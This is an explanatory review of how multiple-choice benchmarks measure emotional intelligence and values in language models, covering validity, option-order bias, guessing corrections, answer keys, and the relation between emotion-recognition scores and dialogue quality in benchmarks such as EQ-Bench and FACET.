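# Multiple-choice tests as measures of social and emotional competence and of values in AI systems

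## What the tests ask and what makes a test valid

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to answer questions and hold conversations. Researchers and developers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks use multiple choice because a computer can mark thousands of answers quickly and different laboratories will give the same answers the same score. The format suits exam knowledge, but researchers have also used it to measure how well a model understands emotions, what it can infer about people's thoughts, how much it knows about a culture, and which moral, political or personal values it holds. The tester writes the options, the model has to pick among them (a forced choice), and the picks add up to a score for a quality such as "empathy" or "benevolence".

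A test is valid if its score measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists have argued over validity since at least the 1950s, when they faced the same problem with personality tests for people.

### Construct validity

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as emotion understanding or benevolence. Testers observe answers and infer the construct from them. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that inference, so it depends on how the score is interpreted. The same answers can be good evidence that a model matches emotion words to short stories but very weak evidence that it is empathetic.

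Several kinds of evidence bear on the inference. Content validity means that the items cover what the test is meant to measure. A test of emotion understanding with forty items on anger and none on shame lacks it. Reliability means that a model gets about the same score on another day, on the other half of the items, or after a harmless change of wording. Reliability alone proves little, since a bathroom scale gives steady readings but can't measure height. Without it, though, the other evidence can't support the inference. Makers of value tests for AI often skip reliability checks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen instruments for eliciting values or cultural orientation from language models and found reliability statistics for three.

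Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is separation from measures of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked both by ranking 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Often, rankings agreed no more closely between benchmarks for the same concept than between benchmarks for different ones. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, frequently produced rankings with almost nothing in common. One popular bias test, BBQ, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, where the right option is that nobody can tell. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The study found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on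 other bias tests.

The same researchers found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format agreed more than two that measured the same concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Two tests can therefore agree because they share a scoring format. Much of this effect came from benchmarks in which a language model grades free text, so the result does not count against multiple choice in particular.

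Predictive validity is how well a test's scores forecast behaviour outside the test. It is arguably the most important kind of validity for tests of social skill and values, because people use models for things other than answering questionnaires.

Few benchmark makers gather all of this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 and an automated screening left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of the 445:

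- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested
- 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items
- 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity
- 35.2% made a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena
- 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results

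These figures are approximate. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own. The 53.4% also reflects a lenient standard, since an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence.

Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory Trace Card* that someone has to say what empathy consists of before anyone can ask whether a test measures it, and that makers of social and moral benchmarks often leave this unstated. One psychological theory divides empathy into sharing another person's feeling, distinguishing oneself from the other, taking the other's perspective, and regulating one's own emotion. A test in which the model reads a short description and picks an emotion label exercises only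 perspective taking, but people then treat the score as a measure of empathy. The paper makes the same complaint about theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and feel, because most tests of it consist of stories about a character with a false belief and leave out feelings.

They propose publishing a short card with each test that states the theory of the ability, the components the test exercises, the task and its scoring rule, and the inferences a score supports, along with their limits. They support the proposal with analysis and examples. Their opening example is Tessa, a chatbot that a US eating-disorder charity withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight, but they cite no earlier benchmark score that had supported using Tessa. They also concede that a card cannot show whether the chosen theory is true, or whether categories made for humans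 fit a machine. It can help readers see the gap between the ability a test is meant to measure, such as empathy, and the task it sets, such as picking an emotion label.

### Competence and disposition

Competence is what a system can do at its best, while disposition is what it tends to do when nobody asks for its best. Many drivers deserve to pass the driving test and still speed every day afterwards.

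Researchers use emotion tests to make claims about a model's competence and value surveys to make claims about its disposition. Emotion tests normally use keyed items, in which one option is scored as correct. On a value survey, both options may be legitimate, in which case the answer shows only which way the model leans. Didenko and colleagues treat this difference as the basic dividing line between instruments.

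Claims about competence and disposition need different evidence. For competence, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that solves items it could not have memorised or guessed has the ability, however seldom it uses it, whereas a failure may come from a confusing prompt. The tester should therefore give clear instructions, room to reason and perhaps several tries. The same help spoils a test of disposition, which should measure how often a behaviour occurs across ordinary situations. A prompt that hints at the approved answer, or reveals that the model is being tested, changes the behaviour being measured. A capable model can work out which answer on a values survey looks kind, so its high score for benevolence may reflect emotional competence instead.

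The error also runs the other way. A curt reply to an upset person does not prove that the model missed the distress.

### One scenario in six formats

Suppose someone misses a deadline and a colleague snaps at them. A tester could build any of these from the scene.

| Format | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Keyed item | You missed a deadline, and a colleague who needed your work snaps at you. What is the colleague most likely feeling? A. Frustration. B. Envy. C. Boredom. D. Pride. (A scores as correct.) |
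| Likert item | "When a colleague snaps at me, I try to understand what is behind it." Answer from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). |
| Pairwise choice | A colleague has snapped at you over a missed deadline. Which matters more now? A. Repairing the relationship. B. Finishing the work. |
| Situational judgment item | A colleague snaps at you over a missed deadline. What would you do? A. Snap back. B. Apologise and agree on a new date. C. Say nothing. D. Complain to the manager. |
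| Open-ended prompt | A colleague snapped at you this morning because you missed a deadline. What do you do next? |
| Live conversation | The model is working as an assistant and has delivered a file late. A tester in the part of the colleague writes, "I needed this on Tuesday. I looked like a fool in there," and keeps the exchange going for ten messages. |

A right answer to the keyed item shows that the model can pick frustration from four options. This is easy when the other options are envy, boredom and pride, and in general the wrong options affect the difficulty as much as the scene does. A right answer does not show whether the model would have thought of frustration unaided or would treat a frustrated person well. The key may also be wrong, since the colleague might mainly be afraid of their own boss.

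The Likert item yields a self-description. People can at least draw on past experience with colleagues when they answer, but a model in a fresh session has no such experience. Its agreement shows how it describes itself when asked, and a link to its conduct needs separate proof. The pairwise choice forces a trade-off that a model can avoid on Likert items by agreeing with all of them. Many such choices together give a ranking, but a single choice cannot show how strong the preference is, or whether the model was indifferent and picked A because it came first.

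Situational judgment items, which are also used in human emotional intelligence tests, fall between tests of competence and tests of disposition. "What should you do?" tests knowledge of good conduct, and experts can decide which answers are correct, while "What would you do?" asks the model to predict its own behaviour. With either wording, if apologising is one of the options, the model doesn't have to think of it unprompted.

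The open-ended prompt removes that help. If the model writes that it would apologise and later ask in private whether something else was wrong, it came up with the idea itself. A person or another language model then has to grade the answer, and both make errors. The answer also still describes only what the model would do on an imaginary morning. The model performs the behaviour being tested only in the live conversation, where the tester can see whether it apologises before making excuses and whether it keeps the same tone after the fourth insult. Such tests cost more to run, each run is different, and the result holds only for that setting and that conversation partner. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the model may have missed the anger, or noticed it and carried on with the file.

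### From output to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each after assigning a probability to every possible next token. A tester with access to those probabilities can compare the ones for "A", "B", "C" and "D" before the model writes anything, and count the most probable letter as its answer. Alternatively, the tester can let the model write and record the letter it gives. The tester can also drop the letters, let the model reply in prose, and decide afterwards which option, if any, the reply matches.

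These methods can give different results for the same model and question. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable opening letter with the written answer on 414 survey questions about public issues. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of the gap, because one letter is always the most probable, even when the model goes on to decline the question. On exam questions, the smallest model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its opening letters. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers are also more stable when the tester alters the options. All of these models are now old, and commercial services rarely reveal the probabilities, so the finding matters most for interpreting earlier studies of models' opinions, several of which relied on opening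 letters.

### Option order and labels

The order of the options can change which one a model picks, even though it doesn't affect which answer is right or which value is at stake. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer on a large exam benchmark to position A, and the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-30B, rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. They also tested whether models favour a position in the list or the letter attached to it. For GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters barely changed the bias (the spread between positions went from 5.5 points to 5.1), but removing them cut the spread to 1.0, which suggests that the bias came mainly from the letters.

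Newer models show less position bias in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2 and found a gap of 3.6 points between its best and worst positions when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 8.1 points, which fell to 1.5 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap. The gap can be much larger in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points even with the step-by-step prompt.

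A model's total score can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the answer options on 1,700 hard academic and legal questions. GPT-6.1-sol, at a low reasoning setting, got six more questions right after the reversal, but 56 of its answers changed from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another. Some of these changes would occur even if the test were repeated with the options in the same order, since models' answers vary from run to run.

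To measure order effects properly, a tester can rotate the options so that each one appears once in every position. A model that sticks to one option then spreads its answers evenly over the letters, so any unevenness must come from questions on which the answer changes. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, turn this into an exact identity:

unevenness of all answers over the letters = flip rate × unevenness among the questions that flip

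Unevenness here is a standard deviation, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's chosen option changes when the options are rotated. Two models with the same overall letter bias may therefore behave differently, with one changing its answer often but favoring certain letters only slightly, and the other changing its answer rarely but favoring them strongly. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options were close in probability.

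This is a concern for anyone who writes value questions, because the options are often close by design and there is no correct answer to anchor the model's choice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found this pattern in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on established moral dilemmas. The form of the question mattered a lot when a model was near a tie and hardly at all when it had a settled view. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action, varying the order and labels of the answers. With "yes" printed first and reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no" by 0.91 on a scale that ends at 1. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position after "yes" for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the usual comparison, but it still favoured the affirmative verdict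 by 0.42 after Huang had balanced out words, labels and positions. Balancing the order of the options is therefore necessary, but it does not remove every bias.

Likert scales have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale shifted a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging scores over different option orders removes the effect of a model's preference for certain positions, but it doesn't help when the correct option stands out by its wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the question on legal exam items and showed only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last of four options 45% of the time and the first 8%, so it scored 65% when the correct answers were all last and 12% when they were all first. Averaging would correct for that. But if only one choice in a situational judgment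 item is polite, a model can pick it out in any order without reading the question.

### Correcting for guessing

On four options a coin-tosser with two coins gets 25%. To take this into account, suppose a model knows the answer to a share p of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With k options its accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 70% on four-option questions into (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. The arts benchmark *MuseBench* (2026) applies this formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. The economics benchmark *STEER-ME* (2025) uses an equivalent rule, which gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one, where k is the number of options. With four options, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones score 70 − 10 = 60.

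The correction for guessing rests on a crude assumption, that people either know an answer or guess at random. The psychometrician Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this "usually totally implausible", though he defended the correction on other grounds. A model that can always rule out two of four options and then picks blindly scores 50% on average, which the formula turns into 33%, even though the model never fully knew an answer. A preference for one letter does not distort the score as long as the tester spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters. Value items have no correct option, so the correction does not apply to them. Guessing on these items shows only as unstable choices, which change when the tester reverses the order of the options.

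### What "the model values X" can mean

If a model usually picks "repairing the relationship" over "finishing the work", a researcher might report that it values relationships above work. That statement can mean three different things, and some are much stronger claims than others.

It may mean only that the model picks the relationship in this test. To show that, the tester needs to run the test repeatedly, with the options in both orders and under different labels, and estimate the uncertainty.

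If a result is taken to mean that the model favours relationships across contexts, the preference has to hold across new wordings, formats, languages and situations, including conversations in which nobody mentions values. Huang gives partial evidence of this kind: graded ratings and decisions in free prose agreed well (a median correlation of 0.87), but both used the same dilemmas with the same story text. Agreement can be much weaker when the task changes. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of open models in which answers to a standard values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of 0.04 with the same model's free-text responses to situations. In another study they cite, elicited values correlated below 0.3 with behaviour in a donation task. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than statements about a single model, since in Didenko and colleagues' own test the ranking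 of models held while individual scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale.

Or it may mean that an internal state favouring relationships causes the behaviour. Answers alone cannot establish this, because a model could give the same answers if it were following an instruction, playing a considerate character or recognising a familiar questionnaire. Researchers have to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks the value, strengthen or suppress it, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted while unrelated abilities stay the same. Didenko and colleagues report that some researchers have done this for cultural values. Strengthening or suppressing the pattern matters because a pattern that only tracks a value may simply represent the topic, and a model needs that representation to write either a ruthless manager or a kind one.

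## Human emotional intelligence tests taken by chatbots

Some psychologists use "emotional intelligence" to mean a collection of traits such as optimism and motivation, which people usually report about themselves. Others mean an ability to reason about emotions, measured with problems that have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six chatbots five tests of this ability. The chatbots averaged 81%, where people had averaged 56%. A University of Geneva press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, reported the conclusion that these systems understand emotions and grasp how to behave with emotional intelligence. News coverage included Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us*.

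### The five tests

All five tests describe situations in words and offer fixed options. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The GEMOK-Blends test has longer stories with clues about thoughts, bodily sensations and facial expressions, and each answer is a pair of emotions. In one story, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band, her heart beats faster, and she wishes the moment would last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "joy and pride".

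The other three tests concern what to do about an emotion. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four actions, such as making an effort to talk to people or leaving. The last two tests are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is set in the workplace. In one item from the Regulation part, a boss responds to a successful project by complaining about neglected work, and the test-taker picks two of four thoughts. In one item from the Management part, a colleague who has just lost his job is crying, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes.

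| Test | Items | Basis of the key | Blind guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 44 | Experts | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | 42 | A theory of emotion | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | Theory and data on emotional cues | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | 28 | Type of strategy | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | 20 | A theory of conflict management | 20% | 45% | 75% |

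The guessing rate depends on the format. It is high for regulation because two of the four thoughts in each question are adaptive, such as accepting the situation, and each earns half a point. Someone who picks two at random averages 50%, and people scored only six percentage points higher.

The researchers tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 around the start of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all six. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, and its scores varied little between runs. Average scores across the five tests ranged from 76% for Gemini to 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek.

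The comparison with people is less reliable. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, several of which used university students. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests to 467 British and American adults, using short forms of the STEM and STEU, the average was 62%. Using that average would reduce the models' lead from 25 points to about 19. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. The reported difference on the STEM is about four standard deviations, but the calculation treats the 60 runs as 60 separate test-takers, when ten runs of one model are more like one person taking the test ten times.

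People and models may also have been doing different tasks on the two Geneva tests. The instructions for people are to choose what they *would* think or do, so someone who tends to brood and answers honestly loses points, even if they know that acceptance is healthier. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. The human scores on these two tests therefore partly reflect disposition, while the models' scores reflect competence. These tests also have the largest gaps, 30 points each.

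The Regulation test has another weakness. Its answer key depends on the type of thought, so "bosses are never fully satisfied" earns credit as acceptance whatever the boss did. A test-taker who can tell calm thoughts from bitter ones hardly needs to read the situation. The Management test is less open to this shortcut because each of its five strategies, from accommodating to competing, is correct in exactly four of the 20 items, so always choosing the kindest option would score about 20%. The models did worst on this test, but their 75% is hard to explain unless they made some use of the situation.

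### Memory or knowledge

The models may have memorised answers during training, since complete lists of the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends items are available online. Copyright protects the Regulation items, which Schlegel and colleagues could not print. If memorisation explained most of the result, the models should have scored clearly lowest on those items, but they scored 86%, their highest mark. That score is partly due to a higher chance of guessing correctly, but after a correction for guessing it is still 72%, against 71% on the STEM and 73% on the STEU. This is decent evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, though copyrighted items can still end up in training data.

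In the second half of the study, the researchers told ChatGPT-4 the right answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items for each test, with answer keys. They refined the prompts until the items had the required form. To check for copying, they had 434 people rate how similar the new situations were to the old ones. Only 13 of the 105 new situations scored 5 or more out of 7 for similarity to any original. Five groups of 90 to 97 adults then each took one original test and its new counterpart.

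On average, people found the new tests about as difficult as the old ones, scoring 63% and 62%, but individual tests differed widely. People scored 93% on the new STEM items, against 69% on the originals, and 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends items, against 68%. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average, which the researchers call strong. The new STEU had an internal consistency of just 0.11, on a scale where 1 would mean that all items rank people alike. The original's was also low, at 0.41. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft a first pool of items but cannot replace pilot studies.

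Writing usable items takes more than recalling old answers, although ChatGPT-4 was given the original items. On several of the new GEMOK-Blends items, only a few people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Those items may have been difficult, or the model's answer key may have been wrong, and the human scores are not enough to tell which.

There is still a good case for taking the 81% seriously, because these are performance tests. A chatbot can call itself empathetic on a self-report questionnaire without demonstrating any empathy, but here it has to find the keyed answer among plausible alternatives. Six models from different companies did so far more often than chance would predict. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how to regulate them. They regard such knowledge as a precondition for useful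 work in emotional settings, so a model that failed would be a poor candidate for, say, a mental health service, and the tests are quite well suited to that kind of screening.

The tests measured the models at their best and collected no data on ordinary interactions. The researchers nevertheless write in the paper's discussion that AI systems can "reliably deliver maximal performance" in every interaction, whereas people's emotional skill varies with mood and fatigue. The team's plain-language account, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, repeats the point. The researchers do leave open how models would cope with real conversations, where cues are ambiguous and spread over many messages, and they warn that small changes to a prompt can disrupt performance. They also note that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer that is correct there may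 be inappropriate elsewhere.

### Who decides which emotion is correct

Psychologists have had to choose a source for the correct answers on emotion tests, and they have changed that source more than once. Arithmetic tests do not require this choice because their answers are the same no matter who marks them.

The makers of a widely used ability test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), first proposed scoring answers by consensus. They reasoned that because emotional expressions and language evolved, the answer most people give is a fair standard. Critics replied that a majority vote cannot identify someone who is more perceptive than the majority. The makers then recommended a vote among experts. If 81% of the experts had chosen an answer, a test-taker who chose it received 0.81 points. *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and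 colleagues, 2003) found that 21 emotion experts and 2,112 members of the general sample favoured many of the same answers, so the change mattered less than one might expect. The experts agreed with one another more than the general sample did, especially where research gave a clear answer.

Another way to set the answer key is to ask the person who had the emotion. The MSCEIT's makers rejected this method because it works only for some questions and because individuals can react in unusual ways, but it has returned in tests of chatbots. *AttuneBench* (2026) takes its key from what participants reported about their own conversations. In a pilot with three human judges and seven conversations, the judges beat every model at naming the reported changes in mood but did badly at identifying what the participants had wanted from the conversation. Seven conversations are too few for a firm ranking,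 but the pilot suggests that the models' lead over people may depend on the kind of key.

The STEU's answer key is based on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates an event. Relief, for instance, follows when something unpleasant ends, so it fits Alfonso's situation. With a theory-based key, the correct answers don't depend on majority opinion, and there is a reason for each one. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, argue for tying tests more closely to emotion theory. But any mistake in the theory becomes a mistake in the key. In one STEU item, Quan is surprised while talking with his wife, and the test-taker has to pick the likely cause. She might have talked much more than usual, raised unusual topics, or had news that differed from what he expected. Any of these could surprise him, but only one is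 scored as correct.

Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, make this objection to single-theory keys and defend what they call veridical scoring. For each part of the test, they gave eight psychologists who had published on emotional intelligence a 12- to 22-page manual summarising the relevant research. The experts rated every option in 159 items as deserving full, partial or no credit, then discussed their disagreements. They discarded six items that had no clear answer. Other intelligence tests are keyed in a similar way, and this is probably the best of the methods so far.

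Setting the answer key still involves choices. Removing unclear items makes the key more defensible but leaves out the ambiguous situations that Schlegel and colleagues worry about. When the items based on short videos proved too easy, Mayer and colleagues withdrew partial credit, so answers the experts had considered partly right now count as wrong.

The answer keys can also mark a chatbot's sensible answer wrong. Dalal and colleagues (2025) gave language models the STEU and then asked people how plausible some of the "wrong" answers were. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with funding from the chatbot company Inflection AI, reports that some of those answers were reasonable readings of the situation. A score of 78% on the STEU therefore does not mean that the models misunderstood the other 22% of the situations.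 The keys might also inflate the models' scores, because a system trained on a lot of academic psychology may use emotion words as appraisal theorists do, while a student uses them as people do in conversation. Nobody has established how large either effect is.

### What the scores mean in people

Even a test with a perfect answer key needs evidence that its scores relate to life outside the test. For people, that evidence is mixed. Mayer and colleagues cite studies in which ability tests of emotional intelligence helped to predict school achievement, job performance, relationship quality and psychological health, even after accounting for other kinds of intelligence.

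Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, gave four emotion recognition tests to 227 adults aged 30 to 60. They also measured crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary) and asked participants about empathy, social confidence and loneliness, among other things. The four emotion tests correlated with one another and formed their own cluster, which is good evidence that they measure something in common. That cluster correlated with crystallised intelligence but not with how well participants said they recognised emotions or functioned socially and emotionally. Hendel and Brysbaert conclude that the tests mainly assess skills close to those measured by cognitive tests.

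This does not discredit the five tests the chatbots took, which cover understanding and managing emotions. Self-reports are also a weak standard of comparison, because people may misjudge their own skill. The makers of the MSCEIT 2 predicted that self-estimates would correlate with test scores at no more than 0.25. The lack of a link with social functioning is harder to dismiss, since people presumably know whether they are lonely.

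Schlegel and colleagues' data on people add to the doubts. Four of the five original tests had internal consistencies between 0.41 and 0.57, well below the 0.7 that psychologists usually want. The STEU and GEMOK-Blends, both tests of emotion understanding, correlated at 0.45 in one group of adults and 0.20 in another. On average, the original tests correlated at 0.32 with a second emotional intelligence test and at 0.24 with a vocabulary test, so they only slightly distinguished emotional skill from word knowledge.

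Even if a test predicted which people treat a crying colleague well, it might not predict how models behave. People who know what calms a distressed person have usually dealt with distressed people and cared enough to learn from it, whereas a model can acquire the same knowledge from text without any tendency to apply it. Validity in people is therefore a reason to try the test on models, but researchers still have to check whether models that score higher also treat people better. Six models with averages between 76% and 84% are too few and too similar for that check.

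Schlegel and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that people and models solve the items in similar ways. Across the 105 items in their comparison, those that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers suggest that people and models may be using the same cues in the text. But badly written or wrongly keyed items would lower scores for both groups and so produce some of the same correlation. The correlation also leaves nearly 80% of the variation in difficulty unshared.

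### Emotion understanding and general ability

An early benchmark shows how hard it is to demonstrate discriminant validity for models, in this case that a test of emotional intelligence measures something separate from general ability. In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) had models read 60 dialogues written by GPT-4 and rate how strongly a character would feel each of several emotions. The score depended on how close the ratings came to reference answers set by Paech, who conceded that no answer was objectively correct.

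Across models, EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, so MMLU scores could account for 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores. Paech took this as a good sign because it suggested that the benchmark captured broad intelligence, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure emotion understanding in particular. In people, Mayer and colleagues put the correlation between emotional intelligence and other broad kinds of intelligence at around 0.60, even after adjusting for measurement error.

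The 0.97 correlation could arise even if emotion understanding in models is partly distinct from general ability, because the models of 2023 ranged from tiny to very large and the larger ones were better at almost everything. Shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children aged five to eighteen for a similar reason. A fairer test would compare models that do equally well on general exams and check whether the differences in their emotion scores reappear on a second emotion test. There is little reason to expect that they would, since EQ-Bench correlated only weakly with the earlier emotion-understanding test whose question format it had adapted. Desai and colleagues' comparison also found weak agreement between benchmarks of the same concept.

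Parks and colleagues object instead that EQ-Bench has a model rate the emotions in a conversation but never take part in one. The benchmark's third version has moved towards testing participation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes how EQ-Bench 3 puts the model into multi-turn role-plays, with scenarios such as a relationship conflict or a workplace dispute that needs a mediator.

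## Recognising an emotion and responding to it in conversation

The high scores that Schlegel and colleagues reported don't measure what the same chatbots would write to someone who is upset. Three benchmarks from 2026 test the same models on both recognising emotions and responding to them. They define a good response differently, and the definition affects which models do well.

### Recognition scores and dialogue ratings in FACET

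*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, from May 2026, introduces FACET, the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and ten tasks. Five of the tasks are keyed, with 60 items each:

- Apparent emotion: name the feeling in a first-person account that expresses it openly
- Hidden emotion: name the feeling behind the last line of a dialogue, where sarcasm or politeness covers it
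- Emotion prediction: name what a character will probably feel, given only the situation
- Social adequacy: pick the best thing to say or do from a list
- Crisis recognition: place a case on a five-level scale of suicide risk

In the three naming tasks, the model chooses among 62 emotion labels, so random guessing would be correct less than 2% of the time on items with a single answer, compared with 20% on the tests with five options.

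The other five tasks have no answer options. A model reads a message from a distressed user and writes a reply, and a judge compares the replies of two models on one quality at a time: how well the tone fits the user's mood, how much understanding the reply shows, whether it helps the user explore the feeling, whether it offers useful ways to cope, and how natural it sounds. Most scenarios consist of one message and one reply, so "dialogue" in FACET is closer to an open-ended prompt than to a live conversation.

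These replies have no correct answer, so the researchers score them by competition and report Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every player has a number. After a game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the win was unexpected. In the standard version, player A's chance of beating player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Under the chess rating formula, a player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of games, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. The researchers calculate their ratings with a related method, TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and they give more weight to clear wins than to narrow ones. As a result, the chess formula fits their ratings poorly. In Chinese, the model Doubao is 427 points ahead of GPT-5, so the formula predicts that GPT-5 would win 8% of their decided comparisons, but it won 35%.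 The ratings are more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring the gaps between them.

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the five keyed tasks and its overall dialogue rating, with ranks in brackets. All nine models date from 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Dialogue, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Dialogue, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (1) | 1088 (3) | 57.4% (1) | 1041 (7) |
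| GPT-5 | 63.0% (2) | 825 (9) | 53.8% (2) | 949 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% (3) | 994 (7) | 53.4% (3) | 1079 (6) |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% (4) | 975 (8) | 47.1% (5) | 1089 (4) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% (5) | 1054 (4) | 44.0% (7) | 1164 (2) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% (6) | 1252 (1) | 49.7% (4) | 1080 (5) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% (7) | 1214 (2) | 46.9% (6) | 1263 (1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% (8) | 996 (6) | 39.8% (9) | 891 (9) |
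| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% (9) | 997 (5) | 43.7% (8) | 1150 (3) |

GPT-5 has the second-best accuracy in both languages but ranks last in Chinese dialogue and second to last in English dialogue. Kimi K2 shows roughly the opposite pattern.

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n models, the correlation is

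ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In Chinese, GPT-5's ranks of 2 and 9 differ by 7, so the squared difference is 49. The squared differences for the other models are 4 for Gemini, 16 for Claude, 16 for Grok, 1 for DeepSeek, 25 for Doubao, 25 for Kimi, 4 for Qwen and 16 for GLM, which brings the total to 156. For nine models, Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 156)/(9 × 80) = −0.30. In English, the squared differences total 158, so ρ is −0.32.

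The correlation is too uncertain to show that better recognition leads to worse replies. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about four times in ten. A rough 95% interval, which treats the nine models as a random sample, runs from −0.8 to +0.5. Removing a single model can also change the result substantially. The Chinese correlation is −0.14 without GPT-5 and −0.60 without Gemini.

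However, nine models are enough to count against a strong positive correlation. A keyed test would need a true correlation of about 0.8 to stand in for a dialogue test, and that value lies well outside that interval. Unlike the models in the EQ-Bench comparison, FACET's nine were all among their makers' stronger ones, so differences in general ability had less scope to make the two scores rise together.

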